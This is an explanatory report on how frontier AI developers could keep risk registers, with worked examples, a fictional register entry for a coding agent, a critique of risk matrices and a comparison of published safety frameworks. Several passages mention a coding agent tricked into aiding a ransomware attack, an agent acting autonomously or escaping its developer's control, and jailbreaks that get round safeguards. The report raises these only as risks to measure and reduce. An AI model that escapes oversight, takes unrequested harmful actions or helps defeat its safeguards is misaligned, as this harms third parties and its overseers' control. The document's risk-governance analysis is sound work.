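# Risk registers and risk treatment for frontier AI developers

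## What are risk registers and the four ways of treating a risk?

A risk register is a maintained record of things that could go wrong for an organisation. Each entry describes one risk, gives its level, names the person responsible for managing it (the risk owner), states the organisation's response and sets a date for review. A small firm can keep its register in a spreadsheet, while a large one may have many registers and special software. Registers are part of enterprise risk management (ERM), in which a company manages all its risks together and in relation to its strategy and objectives, so that directors can compare the risk of a lawsuit with that of a factory fire or a stolen customer database. The company's chosen response to a risk is called its risk treatment. Risk managers usually sort treatments into four kinds: avoiding the risk, reducing it, transferring it to someone else,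 or accepting it.

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They face ordinary business risks, but their decisions about what to train and release can also harm people who are not their customers. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks from their models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards.

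### One risk, from start to finish

The usual method has five steps: identify, analyse, evaluate, treat and review. They follow the international standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018). This section illustrates the steps with an imaginary bakery that supplies cakes to cafés and sells one range as nut-free. All the figures that follow are invented.

To identify the risk, the owner and her staff ask what could stop the bakery from meeting its aims. They write down one answer as a short scenario in which almond flour drifts into a nut-free batch, a café sells a slice, and a person with a severe allergy eats it. The injury would be a third-party harm because the bakery's customer is the café, and the injured person neither owns the bakery nor buys from it.

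To analyse the risk, they estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost. Without precautions, they would expect it in one year out of ten. The staff already scrub the mixers between batches, which they think lowers the chance to 2% a year. A case would cost the bakery about £500,000 in compensation, recalled stock and lost contracts. Multiplying the loss by its probability gives the exposure, which is £50,000 a year without the scrubbing and £10,000 with it. The exposure before counting safeguards is called the inherent risk, and what remains after counting them is the residual risk.

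To evaluate the risk, they compare it with limits they set beforehand. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a company is willing to take to meet its objectives. Companies usually describe it broadly. This bakery, for example, will take chances on new recipes but wants very little chance of hurting anyone. Risk tolerance is narrower. It is the stated level that a particular risk may not exceed, here a 0.5% chance per year of an allergic reaction to a nut-free cake. The risk is 2%, four times that limit. Under ISO's guidelines, a company can then do nothing further, maintain its existing controls, study the risk more, consider treatments, or reconsider the objective that gave rise to the risk.

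The bakery decides to treat the risk. It fits out a separate nut-free room and tests every batch, at a cost of £12,000 a year. It expects this to reduce the chance to 0.4%, which is within tolerance and leaves a residual exposure of £2,000. The head baker, who is the risk owner, reviews the risk by checking the test results each month and reopening the entry whenever a recipe or a flour supplier changes.

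*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a register template that fits all this into a dozen fields. The bakery could fill it in as follows.

| Field | The bakery's entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 7 |
| Priority | High |
| Description | Almond flour enters a nut-free batch and a person with an allergy eats the cake |
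| Category | Product safety |
| Likelihood | 2% a year |
| Impact | £500,000 |
| Exposure | £10,000 a year |
| Response type | Reduce |
| Response cost | £12,000 a year |
| Response description | Separate nut-free room; test every batch |
| Risk owner | Head baker |
| Status | Room under construction |

The likelihood, impact and exposure in this entry describe the risk before the new room opens. Quinn and colleagues call this the current risk. They mostly prefer that term to "inherent risk" because nearly every enterprise has already taken some precaution. A company can add a column for the residual risk it expects after treatment. A longer companion file, the risk detail record, contains review dates, assumptions and the names of the decision-makers.

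NIST illustrates risk appetite and risk tolerance with an e-mail service. The appetite statement is that e-mail shall be available for the large majority of the day, and the matching tolerance is that no interruption in core hours shall last more than five minutes. The terms are not used consistently, even within NIST, where an older publication on information security uses "risk tolerance" for both ideas.

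### Where the method comes from

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, wrote its risk standard for any organisation and any type of risk. The standard gives guidelines on what an organisation "should" do: define the scope and the criteria, name risk owners with the authority to act, assess and treat the risks, monitor the results, and document the process and its outcomes. The drawback of this generality is that a company following the standard must specify for itself how much risk it may take.

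The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) says companies should consider risk when they choose a strategy. Many companies ask only what might disrupt a strategy they have already chosen. COSO also asks whether the strategy fits the company's mission and core values, and what risks each alternative strategy would bring. It says the most significant causes of lost value lie in these two areas. The framework has twenty principles. It expects the board to review and challenge the risk appetite that management proposes, and it warns that enterprise risk management is more than a list of risks.

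*From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a paper COSO later commissioned, criticises the lists more bluntly. It says that registers and heat maps (coloured grids of likelihood against impact) often take significant effort without affecting any choice. It recommends that companies ask whether each such document improves a decision, speeds up execution or makes clear what changes when conditions change. Its evidence comes from interviews and a survey of risk leaders and practitioners, 98% of whom believe that ERM should play a more strategic role in their organisations. People who run ERM programmes might be expected to think so. Their admission that much of the paperwork changes nothing probably deserves more weight, because it runs against their own interest.

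NIST's IR 8286, which contains the register template, deals with cybersecurity. It was first published in 2020, and the current version dates from December 2025. It mainly covers how risk information reaches senior executives. Each important system has a register, the organisation merges the registers, and the executives receive a ranked list of the most significant risks across the enterprise. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) deals with AI directly, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations following it should specify a system's purpose, features, requirements and stakeholders, and the aspects of its setting that will matter. The framework also provides for "use-case profiles", which adapt the guidance to sectors such as finance or healthcare.

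None of these documents is about frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a structured literature review, finds that AI-specific standards, including some from ISO, do not fill this gap. Most of those standards address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task. The review also finds that frontier developers' emerging safety practices are often misaligned with established risk management and may undermine it.

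The first difficulty is setting the scope, because the developer of a general-purpose model has to consider foreseeable misuses as well as intended uses. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other companies build on top of it. In their judgement, methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, which leaves any unlisted risk without an owner or a treatment.

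### Avoid, reduce, transfer, accept

A company avoids a risk by deciding not to start or continue the activity that gives rise to it. The bakery could drop its nut-free range. Avoidance is the surest treatment, but it forfeits whatever the activity would have earned. Quinn and colleagues therefore suggest it when no cost-effective measure would bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and advise counting the lost opportunity as a cost.

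Reducing a risk means making the event less likely or its consequences less severe. The separate room makes the event less likely, while a fast recall system would make the consequences less severe by limiting how many people eat from a bad batch. Reduction can also create new risks. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, an extra login step keeps intruders out of a business system but makes staff who struggle with it less productive.

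A company transfers, or shares, a risk by arranging for another party to bear part of the consequences, usually through insurance or a contract. Some consequences cannot be transferred. An insurer can reimburse the bakery's legal costs but cannot restore the cafés' trust, and the transfer may not help the person who eats the cake.

Acceptance, or retention, means taking no further action apart from monitoring. ISO requires the company to retain the risk "by informed decision", so a baker who has never thought about sesame allergies has not accepted the risk of one. Quinn and colleagues reserve acceptance for risks that are already within tolerance. Treatments can also be combined. For example, the bakery can reduce the chance of an accident to 0.4%, insure against most of the remaining loss and accept the rest.

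The official lists do not match this set of four exactly. ISO lists seven options, three of which are forms of reduction. One of these, removing the source of the risk, comes close to avoidance. For example, a bakery that bans nuts from the building still sells cakes, but gives up everything it made with almonds. Martin's summary of COSO lists five responses and appears to follow the 2016 draft of the framework.

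| Treatment | ISO | Quinn and colleagues | COSO, as Martin summarises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Not starting or not continuing the activity | Avoid | Avoid |
| Reduce | Removing the source; changing the likelihood; changing the consequences | Mitigate | Reduce |
| Transfer | Sharing the risk, for example through contracts or insurance | Transfer | Share |
| Accept | Retaining the risk by informed decision | Accept | Accept |
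| Take more risk | Taking or increasing the risk to pursue an opportunity | A separate list for opportunities: realise, share, enhance, accept | Pursue |

The last row may surprise readers who think of risk management as safety work. If the bakery doubles its nut-free output to win a contract with schools, knowing that more cakes mean more chances of an accident, ISO counts that as treating the risk. This option makes sense only under a particular definition of risk.

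### Two definitions of risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), a safety guide ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission, instead defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people.

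The two can lead to different choices for the bakery. Suppose the owner pays £9,000 a year for insurance instead of building the room, and the insurer would cover £400,000 of a £500,000 loss. The chance of an accident stays at 2%, but the bakery's own exposure falls from £10,000 to £2,000. The room would have reduced the exposure by the same amount, but for £12,000 a year. If the bakery's objectives are purely financial, insurance is therefore the better choice. Under Guide 51, only the room reduces the risk, because it cuts the chance that someone suffers a reaction by four-fifths.

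ISO 31000 can account for harm to outsiders, because its definition of risk does not confine objectives to profit. ISO also states that the justification for a treatment is broader than economics and should take in the organisation's obligations, its voluntary commitments and the views of stakeholders, including anyone a decision can affect. The bakery chose its objectives too narrowly. If the owner had included "injure nobody", she would have seen that the insurance does not serve that objective. But under this approach, the protection of outsiders depends on which objectives a company adopts and how heavily it weighs them against revenue. Guide 51 includes harm to people in the measurement of risk, whatever the company's objectives.

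Ziosi and colleagues take the stages of their process from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for the content, because they consider protecting human life the main objective in a safety-critical field such as frontier AI. They therefore use "risk mitigation" only for measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm, and exclude transfer and acceptance because neither reduces harm by itself. They place acceptance in the evaluation stage instead, where a developer has to determine whether a risk is acceptable and whether to deploy the model.

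Other writers use "mitigation" more loosely. BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*, an entry in an online reference work on business continuity, quotes ISO's 2009 vocabulary, which notes that treatments that deal with negative consequences are sometimes called "risk mitigation". That would include insurance, so a developer that claims to have mitigated the risk of cyberattacks carried out with its model may only have bought liability cover. By Ziosi and colleagues' definition, the developer must have made such attacks less likely or less damaging.

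## What would a frontier developer's register record, and how would it score each risk?

A frontier developer could use the bakery's register template with a few additions. The developer would have more trouble deciding what counts as one risk and which category to put it in. Companies commonly sort their risks as strategic, operational, financial, legal or reputational, which are mostly categories of loss to the company. AI researchers tend to sort risks by the kind of harm or by its cause.

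### Classifying the risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers risks from existing lists and classifies them in two ways. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere maintains the database, which held 1,725 risks from 74 documents in March 2026. The causal taxonomy records the source of each risk (a human, an AI system, or some mixture), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy groups 24 subdomains into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

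The developers' own list of severe risks is much shorter. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), every member's safety framework covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a system pursuing aims that conflict with human intentions. The Forum thinks these frameworks suit risks where the model makes possible something that existing tools such as search engines do not, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could arrive suddenly or prove irreversible. A hiring assistant that marks down older applicants would probably not qualify, although it belongs in MIT's domain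 of discrimination and toxicity. The Forum says many developers also have broader policies for other risks.

A hypothetical event shows how the schemes overlap. A criminal group tricks a developer's coding agent (a model that can run programs and use other software on its own) into helping it break into a software supplier. Ransomware then shuts down several hospitals that use the supplier's product.

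| Scheme | Where the event belongs |
|---|---|
| Corporate categories | Legal: the hospitals sue. Reputational: newspapers name the model. Financial: customers cancel contracts. Operational: engineers suspend the agent. Strategic: the plan to sell agents to large firms stalls |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human; intentional; after deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Cyberattacks and mass harm; dangerous capabilities; security vulnerabilities, because the group got round the model's safeguards |
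| Frontier Model Forum | Advanced cyber threats |

If the agent had broken into the supplier without anyone asking it to, the cause would change from a human to an AI system, and the event would also belong under the Forum's heading of autonomous behaviour.

The corporate categories have no place for the patients. The register records their injuries only if they lead to a lawsuit or press coverage, so a developer that uses these categories alone will give a low score to any harm that nobody is likely to sue or complain about. The categories also overlap, which can lead to double counting. If the legal, security and product teams each write an entry for this event, the merged register will list three owners for one attack, and adding up the exposures will overstate the loss threefold. It seems better to write one entry per event and attach the categories as labels. MIT's domains work well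 as labels because Slattery and colleagues let a risk belong to several. Their causal taxonomy allows only one value each for source, intent and timing, so a developer can sort its entries by any of these without counting an entry twice.

Long lists are most useful for finding omissions. The frameworks in the MIT database cover, on average, 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of them include risks from AI systems interacting with one another. Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use all 24 as a checklist in design reviews. The database has no figures for likelihood or severity, so a developer can use it to add risks to a register but not to rank them. Ziosi and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier research that a taxonomy can look more complete than it is.

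In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say a developer may drop a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must write down its reasons. They also want open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. In their example of something a list might miss, assessors of biological risk may have considered only the dangerous knowledge a model acquires in training, but a model that can take in very long documents can also become helpful to an attacker through what it reads during use.

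### Capability strategy and deployment strategy

Some of a developer's risks come from its capability strategies, such as larger training runs and the automation of AI research. Others come from its deployment strategies, which include releasing open weights (publishing the model's parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it), selling access, giving agents tools, and using models inside the company. The two kinds of strategy need separate entries, partly because different managers make the decisions at different times, and partly because the same model can carry different levels of risk depending on how it is deployed. Meta's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, rates a model according to whether the company proposes a closed deployment, a limited release or open weights.

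A developer that copied its register from existing documents would probably copy their gaps too. Ziosi and colleagues find that many safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and cover access, configuration and the setting of use less systematically. The MIT database has the opposite imbalance, with 62% of its risks arising after deployment and only 13% before. Yet Campos and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike an aircraft, can be dangerous before it enters service, because a loss of control could happen during training.

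The table puts COSO's questions about strategy to an imaginary developer whose mission is to make advanced AI safe and widely useful.

| Strategy | Does it fit the mission? | What risks does it bring? | What could stop it working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Only if safety work keeps pace with capability | Dangerous abilities that nobody predicted | Shortage of chips or power |
| Automating AI research | Only if staff can still check the research | Capability grows faster than safeguards | Undetected errors in the AI's work |
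| Open weights | Widens access, but weakens control | Users remove safeguards; no recall is possible | Rivals sell the model more cheaply |
| Paid access | Funds the work, but excludes some users | Customers misuse the model | Customers move to a cheaper rival |
| Agents with tools | Makes the model more useful | Harmful actions in customers' systems | Customers refuse to grant access |
| Use inside the company | Speeds up safety research too | A little-tested model reaches sensitive systems | Staff come to rely on poor output |

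A developer that asked only the last question would leave the other two columns blank. Nearly all the third-party harms are in the column for risks the strategy creates.

The Forum warns that rapid self-improvement through automated AI research could leave less time to deal with other risks and could outpace the institutions that govern AI. If so, this risk raises the level of many others, and the owner of its entry should list the ones it affects. Internal use is hard to place in MIT's timing categories, which depend on when deployment begins, because a company's engineers might work with a model for months before any customer sees it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that these categories simplify a continuous cycle of release, monitoring and retraining.

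### The fields of an entry

Campos and colleagues propose six fields for each risk. One is the risk owner, who they suggest should be an individual senior manager. Another is the risk level, both inherent and residual, for the company's riskiest model. Recording the level for only one model keeps the register short, but the riskiest model need not be the most capable. An older model with open weights may be more dangerous than a stronger one whose access the company controls, so the owner has to reassess which model is riskiest whenever access changes.

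Key risk indicators (KRIs) are measurable signs of how high the risk is. Campos and colleagues consider the model's capability the most important, but they also want indicators from outside the company, such as growing use of language models by cybercriminals. Capability tests should aim for an upper bound, with testers trying as hard as a real attacker would. Ziosi and colleagues explain that many tests fall short because testers may give the model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than it will have in later use. This makes the score too low, and so the risk level based on it is also too low.

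The key control indicators (KCIs) measure how well the safeguards work, and Campos and colleagues divide them into three types:

- Containment indicators concern the theft of a model or, for an agent, its escape from the company's control. Where no continuous measure exists, a developer can use graded security levels, which outsiders should audit.
- Deployment indicators concern harmful use. An example is the number of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) in a month.
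- Assurance indicators concern positive evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm, such as the share of its network that researchers can reverse-engineer. As of early 2025, according to Campos and colleagues, no process gave a high level of assurance for large language models.

The two remaining fields are an action plan, with dates, responsibilities and resources, and the mapping between KRIs and KCIs. The mapping is the main addition to the bakery's template. It is a rule that if the KRI reaches a certain threshold, the KCI must reach a certain threshold too. The baker had no such rule, so if she changed flour supplier, she would reopen the entry and reassess the risk. A developer with a mapping decides how good its safeguards must be before it knows how capable the next model is.

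A developer would also need a description of the scenario and a review date, which Campos and colleagues do not list. Ziosi and colleagues would add the scope, the assumptions, how the company identified the risk, and a history of changes.

### Why two of the numbers determine the third

Suppose that without safeguards a model would bring a yearly chance *h* of some serious incident. This chance rises with the model's capability, so each KRI score corresponds to a value of *h*. Let *s* be the share of those incidents that the safeguards prevent (the KCI), and *T* the tolerance. The residual risk is *h* × (1 − *s*), and the company stays within its tolerance if

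*h* × (1 − *s*) ≤ *T*.

Fixing any two of these determines the third. If the tolerance is 1% and the model's score implies an inherent risk of 4%, the safeguards must stop at least 75% of incidents, because 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the tolerance is 1% and the best available safeguards stop 80%, the company must keep its models' scores at levels that imply an inherent risk of no more than 5%. If the company releases a model with an inherent risk of 4% behind safeguards that stop 70%, it has accepted a risk of 1.2%, even if its policy states a lower tolerance.

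Campos and colleagues think safeguards are usually limited. Few measures exist against the most consequential risks, so capability is the main thing a developer can adjust. They also say that no AI developer had set an explicit risk tolerance in the form they recommend. Each developer's choice of safeguards implied a tolerance, but outsiders could not tell what it was.

The formula is simple, but *h* and *s* are hard to measure. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must reach a particular level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They concede that developers cannot yet link scores and security levels to risk with any confidence.

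The share *s* is also easy to misread, because a filter that blocks 80% of harmful requests does not prevent 80% of incidents when attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting through, five attempts give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. A developer that wants to use the share of requests blocked as its KCI therefore needs to estimate how persistent attackers are.

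### A fictional entry

The entry below, including every number, is fictional. It concerns the coding agent from the hospital example. The KCI counts whole attack campaigns, including repeated attempts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A criminal group uses the agent in a cyberattack that costs its victims more than $500 million |
| Tolerance | 1% chance a year |
| Risk owner | Vice-president for agent products |
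| Inherent level | 4% a year |
| KRI | Score on a set of hacking tasks. Threshold: 60%. Now: 60% |
| KCI | Share of simulated attack campaigns that the safeguards stop. Threshold: 75%. Now: 80% |
| Residual level | 0.8% a year |
| Mapping | Once the score reaches 60%, the safeguards must stop at least 75% of campaigns, for a residual level of 1% or less |
| Action plan | Security team to add checks on new accounts by June |
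| Review | Every three months, and after any new test of the model or its safeguards |

The safeguards stop 80% of campaigns, so the residual level is 4% × 0.2 = 0.8%, which is within the tolerance. In the spring, testers try a new type of jailbreak and find that the safeguards stop only 70%. The residual level is now 4% × 0.3 = 1.2%, and the owner reopens the entry. The level has risen because the company learned that its safeguards are weaker than it thought, even though the model has not changed and no attack has occurred.

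The owner could strengthen the safeguards until they stop 75% again, or lower the inherent level to about 3.3%, perhaps by withdrawing the agent's more powerful tools from customers whose identity the company has not checked. Campos and colleagues would have the company halt development until its controls meet the threshold.

Arguably the entry left too little margin from the start. Suppose the 80% came from 200 simulated campaigns, of which the safeguards stopped 160. The usual 95% confidence interval then runs from about 74% to 85%, so the first test could not rule out a true figure below the threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin for reasons like this. In Ziosi and colleagues' summary, the margin should allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, later improvements to the model, and people bypassing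 the safeguards. A company that set its KCI threshold at 85% would be aiming for a residual level of 0.6%, and its safeguards would have failed the first test.

### Adding entries together

The combined risk in a register can exceed tolerance even when each entry is within it. Suppose the company has five independent entries like this one, each with a 0.8% chance of an incident per year. The chance of at least one incident in a given year is 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 3.9%. Over ten years at the same levels, it rises to about one in three.

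Whether this breaks the company's rules depends on what the 1% covers. Campos and colleagues describe a quantitative tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. A company that wants to build a strong coding model might give most of the budget to cyber risks. If the 1% is split equally among all five entries, each gets about 0.2%, and the safeguards on the coding agent must stop 95% of campaigns instead of 75%.

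The assumption of independence is doubtful, since one jailbreak might defeat the safeguards on all five risks. If the five incidents always happened together, the chance of at least one in a year would fall from 3.9% to 0.8%. But the chance of all five in the same year would also be 0.8%, whereas with independent risks the chance of two or more is about 0.06%. A company that reports a single total to its directors should therefore say which safeguards the risks share.

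Risks also add up across companies. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the risk their model adds to a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this can lead to "risk creep", where several models each add a little risk and no single addition crosses a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers also choose different baselines, including their own previous model, a competitor's model and an earlier state of the world. An added risk of 0.8% over last year's model is not comparable to an added risk of 0.8% over a world without AI, so a register entry ought to give the baseline and its date.

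### Likelihood times impact

Many companies rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 instead of using percentages. They multiply the two ratings and colour the resulting five-by-five grid from green to red. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5 = 5) then ranks below a moderate risk (3 × 3 = 9).

Whether the order is wrong depends on what the ratings stand for. Suppose a likelihood of 1 means less than 5% a year and a 3 means 20% to 50%, while an impact of 3 means $10 million to $100 million and a 5 means over $500 million. A 30% chance of a $50 million service failure has an expected cost of $15 million a year, compared with $40 million for a 0.8% chance of a $5 billion cyberattack. The matrix ranks the cyberattack lower even though its expected cost is more than twice as large.

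The matrix is even less informative for the fictional entry. The entry's likelihood is 4% before safeguards, 0.8% with them and 1.2% after the new test. All three figures are below 5%, so the score stays at 5 and reflects neither the safeguards' benefit nor their partial failure.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) shows that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, which he calls range compression. He calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. He also finds that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. People cannot categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, so two users may give opposite ratings to the same pair of risks. Most damagingly, he proves that a matrix can do worse than chance when the likelihood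 of risks falls as their severity rises (the blog Eight to Late, 2009, explains the proof).

A small grid shows how this can happen. Chance and impact each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk is "medium" if only one of the two is high and "low" if neither is.

| Risk | Chance | Impact | Rating | Chance × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
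| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

In each row, chance and impact add up to 0.75. Whenever that is true of a set of risks, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. Someone who used the ratings to choose between a medium and a low risk would always treat the smaller one first, whereas a coin toss would pick the larger one half the time. Frontier AI risks probably follow this pattern to some extent, because minor misuse is common and catastrophes are rare.

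Cox concludes that companies should use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements behind them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, proposes that organisations replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. He discusses 24 problems with matrices, including the neglect of uncertainty and the use of arithmetic on ordinal ratings, where a 4 is not twice a 2.

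Defenders of risk matrices reply that critics blame the tool for how people use it. Talbot (2023), in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, considers it just as bad to trust a quantitative analysis without looking at its inputs and context. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* says that matrices quickly show senior managers the most significant issues without swamping them in detail. A Society of Petroleum Engineers summary takes a middle position. It covers a review of 30 oil-industry papers that recommend and demonstrate matrices, and says that companies can correct some of the flaws but that others seem more problematic.

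The defenders are right that a matrix can be corrected, at least in the examples above. Suppose each step on both scales represents a factor of ten, and the company adds the ratings, which corresponds to multiplying likelihood by impact. Let a likelihood of 2 mean 0.1% to 1%, 3 mean 1% to 10% and 4 mean more than 10%, and let an impact of 3 mean $10 million to $100 million and 5 mean $1 billion to $10 billion. The service failure now scores 4 + 3 = 7 and the cyberattack 2 + 5 = 7, which is reasonable because their expected costs are of the same order. The fictional entry's likelihood rating also falls from 3 to 2 when the company adds its safeguards and returns to 3 after the failed test. But 1.2% and 9% still get the same rating, and no choice of bands will remove that problem. A matrix can be a fair way to display a register as long as the owner keeps the percentages and compares those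 with the tolerance.

The EU's Code of Practice, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, lets developers choose between a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. One of the Code's own examples rates a risk's probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high".

### Where the percentages come from

Percentages are an improvement only if they are based on evidence. A nuclear engineer can often start from a component's past failure rate. The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative, and that when developers do give numbers, they often get them from experts rather than historical data.

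Several groups have tried to estimate risk from its component parts, and Ziosi and colleagues summarise their methods. Murray and colleagues break representative scenarios into sequences of steps. They estimate the probabilities and quantities for a world without AI, use benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes them, and combine the results statistically. Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to nine models of cybersecurity risk. Rodriguez and colleagues identify the bottlenecks in an attack and estimate how far AI lowers the attacker's costs at each. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt methods from aerospace and nuclear safety, working forwards from a model's capabilities and backwards from possible harms.

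Experts must supply many of the inputs. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They might be asked which hacking task a model would have to perform before a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. These tasks could form a benchmark whose scores relate to real-world risk.

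The fictional 4% could come from multiplying four estimates. Suppose ten criminal groups are capable of the attack, each has a 20% chance of attempting it with the agent in a given year, each attempt has a 10% chance of success without safeguards, and each successful attack has a 20% chance of costing more than $500 million. The product is 0.04 expected incidents a year, which is almost the same as a 4% chance of an incident when the number is this small.

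The true value of each of the four inputs could be half or double the experts' figure. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the inherent risk lies between about 1% and 15%. If they are all in the same direction, the range is 0.25% to nearly 50%. Longer chains widen both ranges. Ziosi and colleagues find little research so far that explicitly measures or estimates frontier AI risk, and they consider the limits of expert elicitation in this field underexplored. It is therefore hard to judge how wide the published ranges are overall, but an error of a factor of two in each input seems optimistic for events that have never happened.

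The method does not suit some risks. Ziosi and colleagues mention discrimination and harm to human rights, which are difficult to express as estimates, and loss of control, for which there is no relevant history. When severity is hard to measure, Campos and colleagues suggest that a company can describe the harmful outcome in words and put a number only on its probability, though someone must still estimate that probability. For example, the company could set a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

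If the inherent risk is between 1% and 15%, safeguards that stop 80% of attacks leave a residual risk between 0.2% and 3%. The vice-president therefore cannot be sure that her entry is within its 1% tolerance, and the register should give this range next to the best estimate of 0.8%. She can be much more certain about how the residual risk changes than about its level. If the share of attacks that get through rises from 20% to 30%, the residual risk rises by half, whatever the inherent risk is. That gives her good reason to reopen the entry even if she doubts the 4% estimate of inherent risk.

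## What do developers already publish that does the work of a register?

Frontier developers publish much of what a register entry would hold, but they divide it among several documents written for different readers. A safety framework sets out the developer's policy. A system card, released with a new model, gives the model's test results and describes its safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models together every few months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists planned improvements with target dates. In October 2026 Anthropic also published an S-1, the prospectus that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public.

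None of these is a full register, and none shows whether a developer keeps one internally. The version history of Anthropic's (2026) policy includes a 2024 plan for an Executive Risk Council, which would oversee security programmes and follow a risk-based approach aligned with ISO 27001, an information security standard. Such a council would have a use for a register, but the plan does not mention one.

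| Field | Safety framework | System card | Risk Report | Roadmap | S-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A few severe domains | The same domains, for one model | Each threat, in detail | Only through the goal | A very long list |
| Level | Thresholds, rarely a current level | Test results | In words, such as "low" | None | None |
| Owner | Anthropic has one officer for the whole policy; most others have none | None | Two executives approve the whole report | None | None |
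| Treatment | Planned safeguards | Safeguards on that model | Safeguards in place and how well they work | Improvements under way | Safeguards in outline |
| Residual risk | Usually none | Sometimes a judgement | In words | None | None |
| Review date | Varies by company | None | Every three to six months | A target date for each goal | None |

### Safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks for SaferAI, a research organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They turned the method of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria across four equally weighted dimensions. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, from no mention to exemplary treatment. One researcher marked three dimensions, a second marked governance, and two more reviewed every score. A commitment worded "we will"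 earned more than one worded "we may consider", because a company that only promises to consider a step can decide against it without breaking its word.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had on each criterion.

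| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues call analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension, although identification has a slightly lower median. They do so because, as the last column shows, companies could improve a good deal on identification by copying one another, but OpenAI would gain almost nothing on analysis and evaluation by borrowing from the other eleven companies.

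Analysis is also the most important dimension for a register, since it covers risk levels and tolerances. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. No company published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. Even if a company published good tests of its safeguards (*s*), a reader could not check whether *h* × (1 − *s*) ≤ *T*, because the inherent risk (*h*) and the tolerance (*T*) would be missing.

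Some companies do better at describing the risk. Meta's framework lists catastrophic outcomes, such as an attack, automated from start to finish, that takes over a well-protected corporate network. It also sets out threat scenarios and the model abilities that would enable them. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four risk domains, but most do not explain why they chose those and not others. Cohere says it excludes radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it considers the research on them immature. No company commits to a process for finding new domains.

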